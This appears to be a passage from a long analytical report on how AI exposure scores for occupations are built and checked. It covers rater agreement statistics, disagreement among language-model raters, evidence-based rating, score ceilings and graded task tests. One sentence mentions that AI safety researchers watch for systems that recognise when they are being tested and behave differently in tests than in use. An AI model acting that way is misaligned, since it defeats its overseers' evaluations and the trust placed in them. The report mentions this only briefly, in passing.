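| OECD | Evaluations and expert opinion | Required levels in nine domains |
| Cantarella and colleagues | Scores on 383 benchmarks | Similarity of wording |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Raters' beliefs about early-2023 models | The same raters' judgements |

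Some of the variety among the measures is superficial. The benchmark collection that Tolan and colleagues used draws partly on the same Electronic Frontier Foundation project as the index by Felten and colleagues. Cantarella and colleagues' second index, which is based on attention to AI, uses the same document archive as Tolan's team. Nearly all the measures rely on O\*NET's descriptions of jobs, so a mistake in O\*NET can make them agree for reasons unrelated to AI.

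The correlation of 0.86 between the index by Felten and colleagues and GPT-4's ratings is weaker evidence about AI capability than it seems. Different raters answered different questions, but they were also rating different technology. The index uses a list of AI applications that includes video games and the recognition of instrumental music tracks, and the project behind that list had seen little activity since 2017. GPT-4's ratings concern a language model from 2023. If each score tracked the abilities of its own AI, the rankings should differ more than they do. A shared picture of jobs, and a shared idea that AI is for desk work, explain the agreement more easily.

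Scores based on patents don't depend on a rater's beliefs about AI, and they agree inconsistently with other scores. Webb's score is unrelated to both of the others. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) uses patents for a wider group of technologies and finds a correlation with the index by Felten and colleagues, so using patents doesn't by itself explain Webb's result. *Follow the money* (2024) uses the activities of AI startups, which are also independent of raters but show what founders are trying to build more than what works. Lund and colleagues, looking across a decade of measures, cite research by Frank and colleagues in which individual scores correlate weakly and sometimes negatively.

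The OECD's evaluations are partly independent of the crowd's impressions, and they conflict with the ranking by Felten and colleagues. Felten and colleagues rank judges sixth among the most exposed occupations and dining-room attendants seventh from the bottom. In the OECD's results, as Wealth Professional reports them, judges are among the most protected, and food preparation and serving has the third-smallest gap of any major group. AI's command of language improved enormously between the two studies, which should have pushed judges up the list. The order reversed because the two studies measure different things. A judge's work is closely related to what AI does, but it also demands more than AI can yet deliver.

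Usage records are more plausibly independent than any of the ratings, provided that researchers leave out the filter that ties Anthropic's measure to the 2023 scores. Most people who brought their work to Claude had never heard of the rubric, so their agreement with it about which tasks suit AI is stronger evidence than the 0.86, though it is also agreement about a ranking.

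## Whether the raters know what AI can do

The 2023 ratings are new evidence about AI only if the raters could tell from a task statement whether AI would halve the time the task takes. Two raters who know the answer will give the same label, so when labels differ, at least one rater is wrong. Matching labels don't prove that either rater is right, because both may have made the same mistake.

### What 80.8% agreement means

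Eloundou and colleagues compared human labels from 2023 with GPT-4's. The two sets agreed on whether a task has direct exposure (E1) for 80.8% of tasks, but their correlation was only 0.223, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The two figures are compatible because direct exposure is rare. The humans gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 gave it to about 14%. If both had handed out their labels at random, they would have agreed on "exposed" for 0.15 × 0.14 of the tasks and on "not exposed" for 0.85 × 0.86:

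chance agreement = 0.021 + 0.731 = 0.752

Random labels would have matched 75% of the time. The real ones did better by 5.6 percentage points, out of a possible 24.8:

agreement beyond chance = (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) = 0.23

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it nearly equals the correlation.

Counting tasks gives the same result. Of every 100 tasks, the humans labelled 15 as directly exposed and GPT-4 labelled 14, for a total of 29 labels. They disagreed on 19.2 tasks, each of which received one label. The other 9.8 labels went to tasks that both chose. Each of those tasks received two labels, so there were only 4.9 of them. The table shows the same calculation for zeta.

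| Of every 100 tasks (rounded) | Direct exposure (alpha) | Any exposure (zeta) |
|---|---|---|
| Both said exposed | 5 | 43 |
| Only the humans said exposed | 10 | 4 |
| Only GPT-4 said exposed | 9 | 13 |
| Neither said exposed | 76 | 40 |
| Agreement | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 75% | 50% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Correlation | 0.223 | 0.654 |

The humans and GPT-4 arrived at almost the same total for direct exposure, but this is weak support for the headline figure of 15% because GPT-4 picked only a third of the tasks that the humans had picked. Raw agreement on zeta is barely higher than on direct exposure, but it is much stronger evidence of real agreement because random labels would have matched only half the time. Beta falls between the two, with a correlation of 0.591.

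The agreement rates also show where the two sides differed. With E3 counted as E2, leaving three labels, they agreed on 65.6% of tasks and disagreed on 34.4%. They disagreed about whether E1 applied to 19.2% of tasks and about whether E0 applied to 17.9%. These two figures add up to 37.1%, which exceeds 34.4% because tasks that one side labelled E0 and the other E1 are counted twice. Those tasks are therefore 2.7% of the total. The two sides were split between E1 and E2 on 16.5% of tasks, and between E0 and E2 on 15.2%.

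The raters seldom disagreed about whether a task was out of reach or easy for a chatbot, but they disagreed far more often about whether a chat window was enough. This is awkward because E1 is the label that concerns a model people could already use. The raters' experience with chatbots is a good reason to trust alpha more than zeta, but the agreement figures are a reason to trust zeta more.

Some of the mismatch arose because the humans mostly labelled broad activities while GPT-4 labelled tasks. But the team had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its labels closer to a set of human ones, which should have raised agreement. GPT-4's labels also changed with the rubric's wording. When the team gave it a second version of the rubric, its labels for direct exposure correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.611.

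### Knowing the models and knowing the work

A rater judging whether AI would halve the time a task takes has to know what the model can do and what the task involves. The human raters of 2023 had worked with OpenAI's models, so they were well placed to judge what the models could do.

The human annotators were badly placed to judge what the work involved. Eloundou and colleagues report that the annotators mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labelled it, so they could not tell a casino cashier's transactions from an online merchant's. The researchers add that the group was not occupationally diverse, which may have biased its judgement of how reliable models are in unfamiliar jobs, and that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth. They treat neither the human labels nor GPT-4's as ground truth.

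Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements rigorously, but they noticed three places where people and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck". One was work such as meetings, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. Another was work where a rule or norm calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. The last was work that existing software already automates, such as making reservations. In all three, two raters could agree about the model's abilities and still choose different labels, so low agreement does not come only from ignorance about AI. These disagreements make capability about as hard to infer as ignorance would, because a label doesn't show which consideration decided it.

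### The same rubric with newer raters

Yin and colleagues (2026) varied only the rater, giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the 2023 rubric and identical tasks. Pairs of models agreed on between 57% and 73% of labels. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives the averages behind the 3.6-fold difference as 0.14 and 0.51.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a summary from Michelle Yin's institution, describes these averages as 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks. It separately reports that "high risk" occupations make up 3% of the total according to one model and 51% according to another. However, in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion article in IZA World of Labor, Yin presents 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The paper's abstract supports Northwestern's description,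 because it gives a ratio of 3.6 for mean exposure, and 0.51 is 3.6 times 0.14.

Differences for single occupations can be even larger. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed by GPT-4's original labels, just over 50% by GPT-5's and 80% by Claude's. Claude also rated accountants highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. Mint's *Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which jobs are most exposed* adds that the models differed most on supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and agreed more on physical jobs. Claude rated managers highly exposed, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores.

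Newer models may give higher scores because AI has improved and their training data describe the improvement. The Financial Times raises this possibility and reports that Yin thinks it explains part of the pattern. It would fit GPT-5's scores, which were about twice GPT-4's, but it can't explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which both came out in 2025. Newer raters also don't always give higher scores. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, a reworked version of their study of British jobs, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate the same tasks. Average exposure fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then fell back to 0.35.

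Yin suggests instead that the disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about what "exposure" means. It could mean that AI can do part of a task or most of it, that productivity will rise, or that jobs will disappear. That is a fair complaint about public debate, but the rubric does specify a meaning, which is that AI must halve the time a task takes at equal quality. The narrower question it leaves open is what each task involves. Supervising a factory floor, for example, could consist mainly of schedules and reports, or of walking around and talking to people. A rater who pictures the schedules will give a higher score than one who pictures the walking, regardless of what either thinks AI can do.

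### What survives the disagreement

If one rater puts average exposure at 0.14 and another at 0.51, at least one of them is off by 0.185 or more, half the gap between them. The error could be much larger, and the scores don't show which rater made it. Comparing the scores with recorded use of AI can't establish the level of capability, because use also depends on adoption. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4, the oldest of the raters, does best in that comparison.

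Averaging the raters doesn't solve the problem either. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = true exposure + shared bias + the rater's own bias + noise

Averaging shrinks only the last two parts. Comparing raters cannot detect the shared bias, because it enters every rating in the same way as true exposure does. A shared bias is quite likely because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published articles and studies about which jobs are exposed to AI.

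Raters seem to agree more on how tasks rank than on how high to score them, and the figures from Yin and colleagues are weak evidence of this. Two of the raters had average scores of 0.14 and 0.51. Changing the label on 1% of tasks moves an average by at most 0.01, so these two must have disagreed on at least 37% of tasks. No pair disagreed on more than 43%, which leaves at most six percentage points of further disagreement. Half of that must have gone in each direction to keep the averages the same, so the stricter rater can have given the higher label on at most about 3% of tasks. This estimate is rough because the averages are for jobs and the labels are for tasks. Almost all the disagreement ran one way, as it would if the raters ranked tasks similarly but applied different thresholds.

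A rater who gives generous exposure scores, especially for management, will move managers up the ranking, and Claude's scores suggest something like this. Yin says that the models' rankings "barely correlate".

Henseke and colleagues found much better agreement on ranking. The rank correlation across tasks was between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair of their nine raters, although the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the rater. Their rubric, which asks for probabilities instead of a single label, probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. When they gave one of their models the 2023 rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its own ratings under their rubric, lower than the correlation between any two different models.

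The broad features of the ranking hardly depend on the rater. All nine raters put physical strength and physical stamina in the last two places among 44 activities, and ranked reading and writing long documents fairly high. Workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations ranked 37 percentile points above those in the two less skilled groups, and the gap was at least 31 points for every rater. Finer distinctions depend more on the rater. The top two groups were only four points apart, and two raters reversed their order. Media professionals ranked anywhere from first to 15th among 78 occupations, depending on the rater.

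High correlations of this kind may be weak evidence about AI, because they can arise even when raters agree only that a chatbot can't do manual work. Suppose two raters give a score of 0 to the half of all tasks that are manual. For the other half, each rater's scores average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two raters' scores are unrelated. The correlation across all tasks is still 0.89.

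Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found something close to this in real data. Their index rates how feasible it would be to train an AI system on a task by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and is rewarded for good results. Across all tasks, the occupation scores correlate at 0.85 with the human beta scores of 2023. When they left out physical tasks, the correlation was −0.10. The two indices measure different things, so they need not agree, but the drop shows how much of a high correlation between exposure scores can come from physical work alone.

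Their own three raters agreed closely. The correlations between the raters' occupation scores were about 0.97, and the average scores were fairly similar, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Under the rubric, raters first decide whether a task needs a body and then give eight separate scores, including one for how easily someone could check the result. Detailed questions evidently make language models more consistent, so the wide spread that Yin and colleagues found is not inevitable. But 44% of tasks got a zero at the first step, which makes any two raters more likely to agree. The index also concerns what AI could learn rather than what it can do now.

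### Giving the raters evidence

Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi at MIT proposed a repair in May 2026. Their paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argues that nobody should accept exposure scores that come only from a language model's unaided judgement. (The same group's index of November 2026 develops the method further.)

They first showed that such judgements can be fragile. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into their answers. With a bare prompt, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of tasks, even though the tasks, rubric and model stayed the same.

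They then built a system that searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each task. The rater receives up to six passages, together with O\*NET survey answers about the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face and how responsible they are for other people's safety. The rater must also split the task into parts and rate each one before choosing a label. With these changes, the share of labels that changed with temperature fell below 1.6%.

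That is a large gain in stability, but stable ratings can still be inaccurate. For example, a rater that labelled every task E0 would give the same labels at any temperature.

It is also doubtful that the evidence about AI produced most of the gain. The search found a usable passage for at least one task in only about 60% of occupations. If the other occupations contain 40% of the tasks, and their labels had stayed even half as unstable as before, they alone would have accounted for changes in 4% of all labels, more than twice the total the researchers observed. The stability in those occupations must have come mainly from the survey answers and the instructions, which contain no new information about what AI can do.

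To test whether the new labels were better as well as steadier, the team looked at tasks where the two methods disagreed. According to the abstract, both automatic and human judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of these. For the human judges, the results section gives 70.1%, against 24.3% for the other label and 5.6% for neither. Excluding the "neither" judgments raises the first figure to 74%. Five people judged 200 cases, seeing the two labels in random order without the reasons for them. All five had co-written the paper or belonged to its authors' research group, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.36.

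In most of the disputed cases, the bare prompt had produced E1 and the longer one produced a more cautious label, E0 or E2. A judge who always chose the more cautious label would therefore have favoured the new method most of the time without knowing anything about the task. The human judges may well have had better reasons, but they too were reading a sentence and estimating what AI could do with it, so the exercise shows only that they found one set of estimates more plausible than the other.

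Mouchel and colleagues also compared their scores with Anthropic's observed exposure. The correlation rose by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model, which modestly supports the ranking. They also see it as an advantage that the new scores are lower on average and so closer to recorded use. But they also warn that use can severely understate what AI can do. If it does, bringing the scores closer to use may make them worse estimates of capability.

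For some occupations, the new scores may be too low. Sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing score 30% to 37%, depending on the model, compared with 62% in the 2023 scores and 63% in Anthropic's measure of actual use. Recorded use doesn't prove that Claude halves the time for those tasks, but it makes such a low score hard to explain. Even with the same evidence, the models' scores were sometimes far apart. For customer service representatives, two models gave scores of 50% and 54%, and the third gave 88%.

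### Are news articles evidence of capability?

Some of the material is good evidence. If an abstract reports an experiment in which workers finished sooner with an AI assistant and their work was graded for quality, it is direct evidence about whether AI saves time on that kind of task. A news report of a company that withdrew a chatbot after it gave customers wrong answers is also informative. Raters who have read such things are better placed to judge what AI can do.

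Most news about AI is weaker evidence than this. Articles about product launches usually repeat the seller's claims about what the product can do, and a firm that abandons a tool seldom announces it. More than half the articles in the collection came from two outlets, Yahoo and Forbes. The articles date from 2025 and early 2026, but the rubric is about an AI agent of 2026, so many of them describe older systems. Mouchel and colleagues recognise that news can be too optimistic, and they included the survey answers partly to offset this. But those answers describe the workplace, so a rater can learn from them that a nurse is responsible for patients' safety, but not how often a model gets a dose wrong.

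The team selected abstracts of papers on AI, labour and economics, a field in which exposure studies are prominent. If the search returns the abstract of an exposure study, the rater may be treating an earlier rater's opinion as evidence.

The search also found much more for digital occupations than for construction and production, where journalists write less about AI. When the search finds nothing useful, the instructions require the model to report this and use its own reasoning, which is the unaided judgement the method was meant to replace.

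Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not the truth about exposure, and they doubt that such a truth currently exists. That doubt is reasonable for exposure as a whole, because so many choices go into a score. The capability component is easier to establish, because once someone has fixed the system, the task and the standard of quality, a grader can examine what the system produces.

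## Whether the scores can register progress and high ability

The scores could not have recorded how good AI later became at mathematics, even if every rater in 2023 had known exactly what AI could do. GPT-4 labelled all of mathematicians' tasks as directly exposed, so the occupation's score was already 100%.

According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), language models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and began to ace high-school competitions only in 2025. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, which had stumped mathematicians for 80 years, and larger results followed within months.

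### From arithmetic to open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof was one of many. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a single model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, mostly from one prompt per problem. It tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

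Anthropic followed on 2 December with a result on the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps some line in place, and that mathematicians use such lines to break a transformation into simpler pieces. For decades nobody knew whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. An internal Claude model showed that it does not by constructing a transformation of a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checkable version of the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed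 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

Mathematicians still score 100% on GPT-4's labels, so their score cannot rise to reflect any progress AI has made since 2023. This holds even if the rating was too high at the time, as the trouble with arithmetic suggests.

The human raters left more room for scores to rise. They too rated mathematicians fully exposed, but only under zeta, which gives full credit for tasks that need added software. Eloundou and colleagues list the five occupations with the highest human scores under beta, and mathematicians are not among them, so their beta score was at most 77.8%, the fifth-highest. When every task is exposed in some way, beta equals 50% plus half of alpha, so alpha was at most about 56%. The human raters therefore thought that at least 44% of mathematicians' tasks needed more than a chat window. Using their labels, a later study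 could have recorded some progress in mathematics as tasks moved from E2 to E1, but the score would have reached its maximum well before AI could resolve the Unique Games Conjecture.

### The ceiling

Exposure scores can register only so much ability because they cap the credit for each task. An AI system that halves the time a mathematician needs for a routine proof earns the same full credit as one that finds, within hours, a proof that every expert has missed for decades.

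A graded scale is of limited help because it barely separates systems that already save most of the time. Suppose a task takes 100 hours by hand. A system that cuts this to 50 hours saves 50%, one that cuts it to one hour saves 99%, and one that cuts it to six minutes saves 99.9%. The last system is ten times as fast as the second but scores less than one percentage point higher. For an open problem, the saving has no clear meaning. The rubric compares a worker of average expertise with and without AI, and a mathematician of average expertise would never have settled the invariant subspace problem. There is also no human solution against which to judge "equal quality".

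An exposure score of 100% hides failures as well as successes. Even if each of OpenAI's manuscripts settled a separate problem, the model solved fewer than one in five of the problems it tried. That rate is extraordinary for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but a reader who treated the exposure score as a measure of ability would conclude that AI had no room to improve in mathematics.

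GPT-4 rated only mathematicians as 100% exposed under alpha or beta. Under zeta, it gave that rating to 86 occupations, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries, while human raters gave it to 15. Eloundou and colleagues caution that a high score does not necessarily mean that AI can fully automate the tasks. The zeta score for accountants could therefore stay the same even if AI went from halving the time their work takes to making accountants unnecessary.

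The ceiling matters less for the economy as a whole, because most tasks did not have the maximum score in 2023. On GPT-4's labels, the average task scored 0.35 under beta. If every E2 task became E1, the average would rise to 0.56. It would then rise no further until AI began to halve the time for tasks labelled E0, many of which require manual work or physical presence. Repeating the scoring can therefore show AI becoming useful for more kinds of work, but can hardly show improvement where it is already useful.

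O\*NET lists what people do in their jobs, so exposure scores leave out abilities that no job requires. For example, no mathematician's job description includes attempting 4,000 open problems in one project, and no occupation involves recognising when one is being tested. AI safety researchers watch for the latter ability because a system that has it could behave differently in tests than in use. Lund and colleagues make the related point that a fixed list of tasks misses new kinds of work that AI creates.

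### The age of the 2023 scores

The 2023 scores mix GPT-3.5, the model family then behind ChatGPT, with GPT-4, which inspired the rubric and did the machine rating, and with software that did not yet exist. They are nevertheless often described as a snapshot of one model. Eloundou and colleagues expected the result to become outdated, and wrote that their work would "necessarily" miss the models' evolving potential.

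Researchers kept using the scores anyway. Mouchel and colleagues find them in employment studies from 2026 and attribute this partly to the original design, which did not include a way to repeat the measurement. Lund and colleagues chart a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the scores. One Danish study of chatbot adoption used them to choose which occupations to follow. An old ranking may be good enough for choosing occupations, since translators were more exposed than roofers in 2023 and still are, but it does not show what AI can do in 2026.

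Lund and colleagues report a 26% gain for the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4 scores 126 on the index, and the best models of June 2026 score about 159. Their chart shows the studies that rely on the 2023 scores as a flat line at 126, while the line for the best models rises.

The 26% rise shows that newer models do much better on the tests in the index, but it does not mean that AI can do 26% more tasks or that exposure scores should be 26% higher. The percentage has little meaning because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch had set every value 100 points lower, the same progress would have taken the best models from 26 to 59, a rise of 127%. The 33-point gap can be compared with other gaps on the index, but not with a share of tasks.

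The index also does not show how much the economy has changed, because economic effects lag well behind the best models, as Lund and colleagues stress. Their comparison therefore shows that the 2023 scores are out of date, but it cannot be used to correct them.

### How the integration weight changes the answer

The index that Mouchel and colleagues published in November 2026 is a serious attempt to replace the old scores. Seven open-weight language models (which anyone can download and run) rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks against a rubric written for an AI agent of 2026. The main version of the index weights the models equally, and a second version weights them so that the combined score fits recorded use of Claude as closely as possible.

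The new index can count more or fewer workers as exposed than the old scores do, depending on the integration weight, which is the credit given to E2 and E3 tasks. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above one half.

| Integration weight | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
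| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With a weight of 0, both versions of the new index count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, but with a weight of 1 they count far fewer, because the new raters are much less likely to rate a task as exposed through added software. GPT-4 assigned E2 or E3 to 41.4% of tasks in 2023, whereas the seven models did so for between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven rated a larger share of tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4, which did so for 13.5%.

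The weight also affects the ranking of occupations. The correlation between the rankings from the fitted version and the 2023 scores is 0.92 when the weight is 0.5, but falls to 0.54 when it is 0. Much of the agreement between the old and new rankings therefore depends on counting software that the rated system does not include.

The group's view that no data can settle the weight on E2 is right for an index meant to guide retraining policy, where the question is how much unrealised potential ought to count. There is less room for choice when estimating what AI can do now, because software that nobody has built should not count as a current capability, and researchers can test the software that exists. E2 covers both. A rater may give the same label to a task that needs a connection to a company's customer records, which many firms could set up today, and to one that needs a product nobody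 has made. Two separate labels would make the score easier to interpret.

### Scoring the same tasks again

Defenders of exposure scores can reply that old scores are easy to update because the rating takes few resources to repeat. Dominski and colleagues repeated it for four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They date the start of widespread use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

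At each stage, their raters estimated the percentage of a task's time that AI could save (A), the percentage of the task it could complete to a professional standard without a person (B), and the percentage on which people keep an advantage (C). The exposure score is the average of the three, with C reversed:

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 20% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on half of it, the score would be (60 + 20 + 50) / 3, or about 43. Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 at the first stage to 27, 36 and 45 at the next three. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% for chatbots to 41% for agents.

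This measure can register higher levels of capability than the 2023 labels. If a system goes from halving a worker's time to doing the whole job, both A and B rise. But B is capped at a professional standard, so work better than any professional's does not raise it further.

The same three language models also rated the same subtasks at every stage, so a constant bias in a model's ratings could not create a false rise. But the biases did not stay constant. OpenAI's model gave the highest average rating at the first stage and the lowest at the last, while Anthropic's went from lowest to highest. Their ratings therefore differed on how much AI had improved, as well as on its level.

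Another problem is that the raters read descriptions of the four stages and did not examine any system's work. A rater told that one system converses and another also reasons and acts will probably score the second higher, whatever either can do. The rise from 12 to 45 may well be about right, but it shows only how three language models scored descriptions of AI's history.

Checking the scores against workers' reported use of AI gives mixed results. The rise in an occupation's score from the first stage to the last correlates at 0.71 with the share of its workers who report using generative AI, and the rise from chatbots to reasoning models correlates at 0.77. But the 2023 scores correlate at 0.73 under zeta, so updating them for three more years of AI progress added little to the prediction of who uses it.

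Mouchel and colleagues plan for repetition differently, with software set up to issue dated releases and keep the earlier ones so that anyone can compare two releases task by task. The software rates a task again only when the five most relevant passages in its collection of news and research change, so a task will keep its old label if journalists and researchers do not write about the progress made on it. In the version tied to Claude use, the software also refits the raters' weights for each release, so the mix of raters can shift between releases. The version with equal weights avoids this, and the group recommends it for describing capability.

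### Separating the rater from the system

When the average score changes between two studies, the total alone does not show how much of the change came from each of three sources:

change in score = change due to the AI system + change due to the rater + change due to the rubric and prompt

Comparing the 2023 scores with the new index gives a misleading picture of progress. On the tasks that both cover, the average score was 0.348 in 2023, while the new raters averaged 0.465 with little guidance and 0.311 with more. Read as a trend, the first new average would mean that AI became more useful after 2023, and the second that it became less useful. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 in the version fitted to Claude use, although speech recognition did not get worse in those years. Mouchel and colleagues state that the rubric, the raters and the prompt all changed at once.

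The raters' own knowledge can bias a trend in either direction. A newer model may rate AI more generously because it has read more praise of it, or underrate it because its knowledge is out of date. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later and being told that no counterexample existed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had at first doubted its own result on the Riemann zeta function, possibly because its training had taught it about the limitations of AI models. The seven raters in the new index have a similar problem because they are fairly small models judging what larger ones can do.

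Researchers could separate the rater's effect on the scores from the system's by having each rater judge each system on the same tasks with the same rubric. Suppose an older and a newer rater both judge a system from 2023 and one from 2026, with these invented results.

| | 2023 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Older rater | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Newer rater | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A study that used the older rater in 2023 and the newer one in 2026 would report a rise of 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.55. In the full table, each rater's score rises by only 0.10, so the other 0.15 comes from changing raters. If the newer rater had instead given the 2026 system 0.70, the two raters would disagree about the amount of progress (0.10 against 0.25), and their ratings alone would not show which was right. Dominski and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among their three raters.

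The raters would need more than a system's name, because an older model's training data doesn't cover newer systems. Researchers could give them a file of each system's attempts at a range of tasks, including failures, with the name and date removed. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers could also show some raters the same file once dated 2023 and once dated 2026, since any difference between the two scores would not reflect ability.

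Two raters could still agree on an improvement of 0.10 and both be wrong. To catch such shared errors, researchers would have to run both systems on a random sample of the tasks, have people who do that work grade the results, and compare the measured improvement with the rated one. The grades should distinguish adequate work from expert work and from work beyond any expert, or the ceiling would return. Open-weight raters suit such a study because researchers can keep exact copies and run them again years later. The ratings would cost little, and most of the money would go to the graded sample, because people would have to assemble realistic files and judge the finished work.

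## How exposure scores compare with direct tests on work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech research group, comes close to the check that exposure ratings need. It starts with the same O\*NET task statements that exposure ratings use, but AI systems attempt the work and people who have done the job grade the results. The researchers collected more than 60,000 grades for answers by 41 language models, covering 6,648 tasks. They wanted to know whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time (crashing waves) or gradually on many tasks at once (rising tides), but their data are just as useful for judging exposure scores.

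### From task statement to grade

Task statements are too general to attempt as written. For example, "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes" doesn't specify a meal or a tax rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 turn each statement into specific problems of about 150 words. In the problem for this task, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills for a party of five, accounting for a happy-hour discount on starters, different tax rates for food and alcohol, a gift card, and a plate of calamari shared between two of the bills. GPT-5 also checked that each problem needed only a written answer, included all the necessary information and covered a meaningful part of the original task. Problems that failed went back for rewriting.

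Five of the 41 models answered each problem, in no more than 700 words. The team recruited graders through the survey platform Prolific and required them to have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader first confirmed that the problem was realistic and representative of the task, then scored the five answers without being told that AI had written them.

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 9 by estimating how a manager would regard it. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7, the pass mark, meant it met the minimum requirements without edits. An 8 meant it matched the work of an average worker, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. One poor answer to the restaurant problem charged each of two bills $6 for half the calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 after the discount.

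Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. These averages include some old and very small models. For the leading models of each quarter, the team fitted this relationship:

log-odds of passing = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × years

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. "Minutes" is how long a person would need for the task, and "years" runs from the start of 2023 to the model's release. For a 90-minute task, the formula gives log-odds of 0.40 (a 60% chance of passing) for a model from the second quarter of 2024, and 0.92 (71%) for one from the third quarter of 2025. If the trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 would pass about 81% of the time. This last figure is an extrapolation, because the newest model in the study came out in August 2025.

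This is better evidence of a trend than any exposure score. Old and new models were tested on the same pool of problems with the same prompt and pass mark, and all the grades came from the same survey, so a change of rubric or rater can't explain the rise. The pass rate itself is less certain. In March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated from about 17,000 grades that models from the second quarter of 2024 passed about 50% of the time on tasks of three to four hours. The July formula gives about 57% for the same models and task length.

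### A test of tasks that GPT-4 had chosen

The study tested a filtered set of O\*NET tasks, not a random sample. Before GPT-5 wrote any problems, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model would save on each of 18,786 tasks. The team kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. This first step is itself a rated exposure study. The team gave GPT-4 instructions that resemble the 2023 rubric with a lower threshold, and also had it consider technology that might reach the market in the next year or two.

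The 60% pass rate therefore applies only to tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable for AI. If AI failed every task GPT-4 screened out, the pass rate for all of O\*NET would be 0.626 × 0.60, or about 38%. Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, a summary for MIT's business school, quotes Mertens's warning against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

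Selection matters even more when comparing kinds of work. In the March version, legal work had the lowest pass rate, 47%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 73%. In July, with more than three times as many grades, legal work was still lowest, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair was still highest, at 69.0%. This looks like the reverse of the usual exposure ranking, in which office work scores far above repair work.

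The next table adds the March version's figures for the share of each family's tasks that passed GPT-4's screen. The last column is the product of the two percentages, again on the assumption that AI would fail every task GPT-4 rejected.

| Job family | Tasks that passed the screen | Pass rate on tested tasks | Implied pass rate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |
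| Management | 91% | 56.0% | 51% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Office and administrative support | 81% | 63.9% | 52% |
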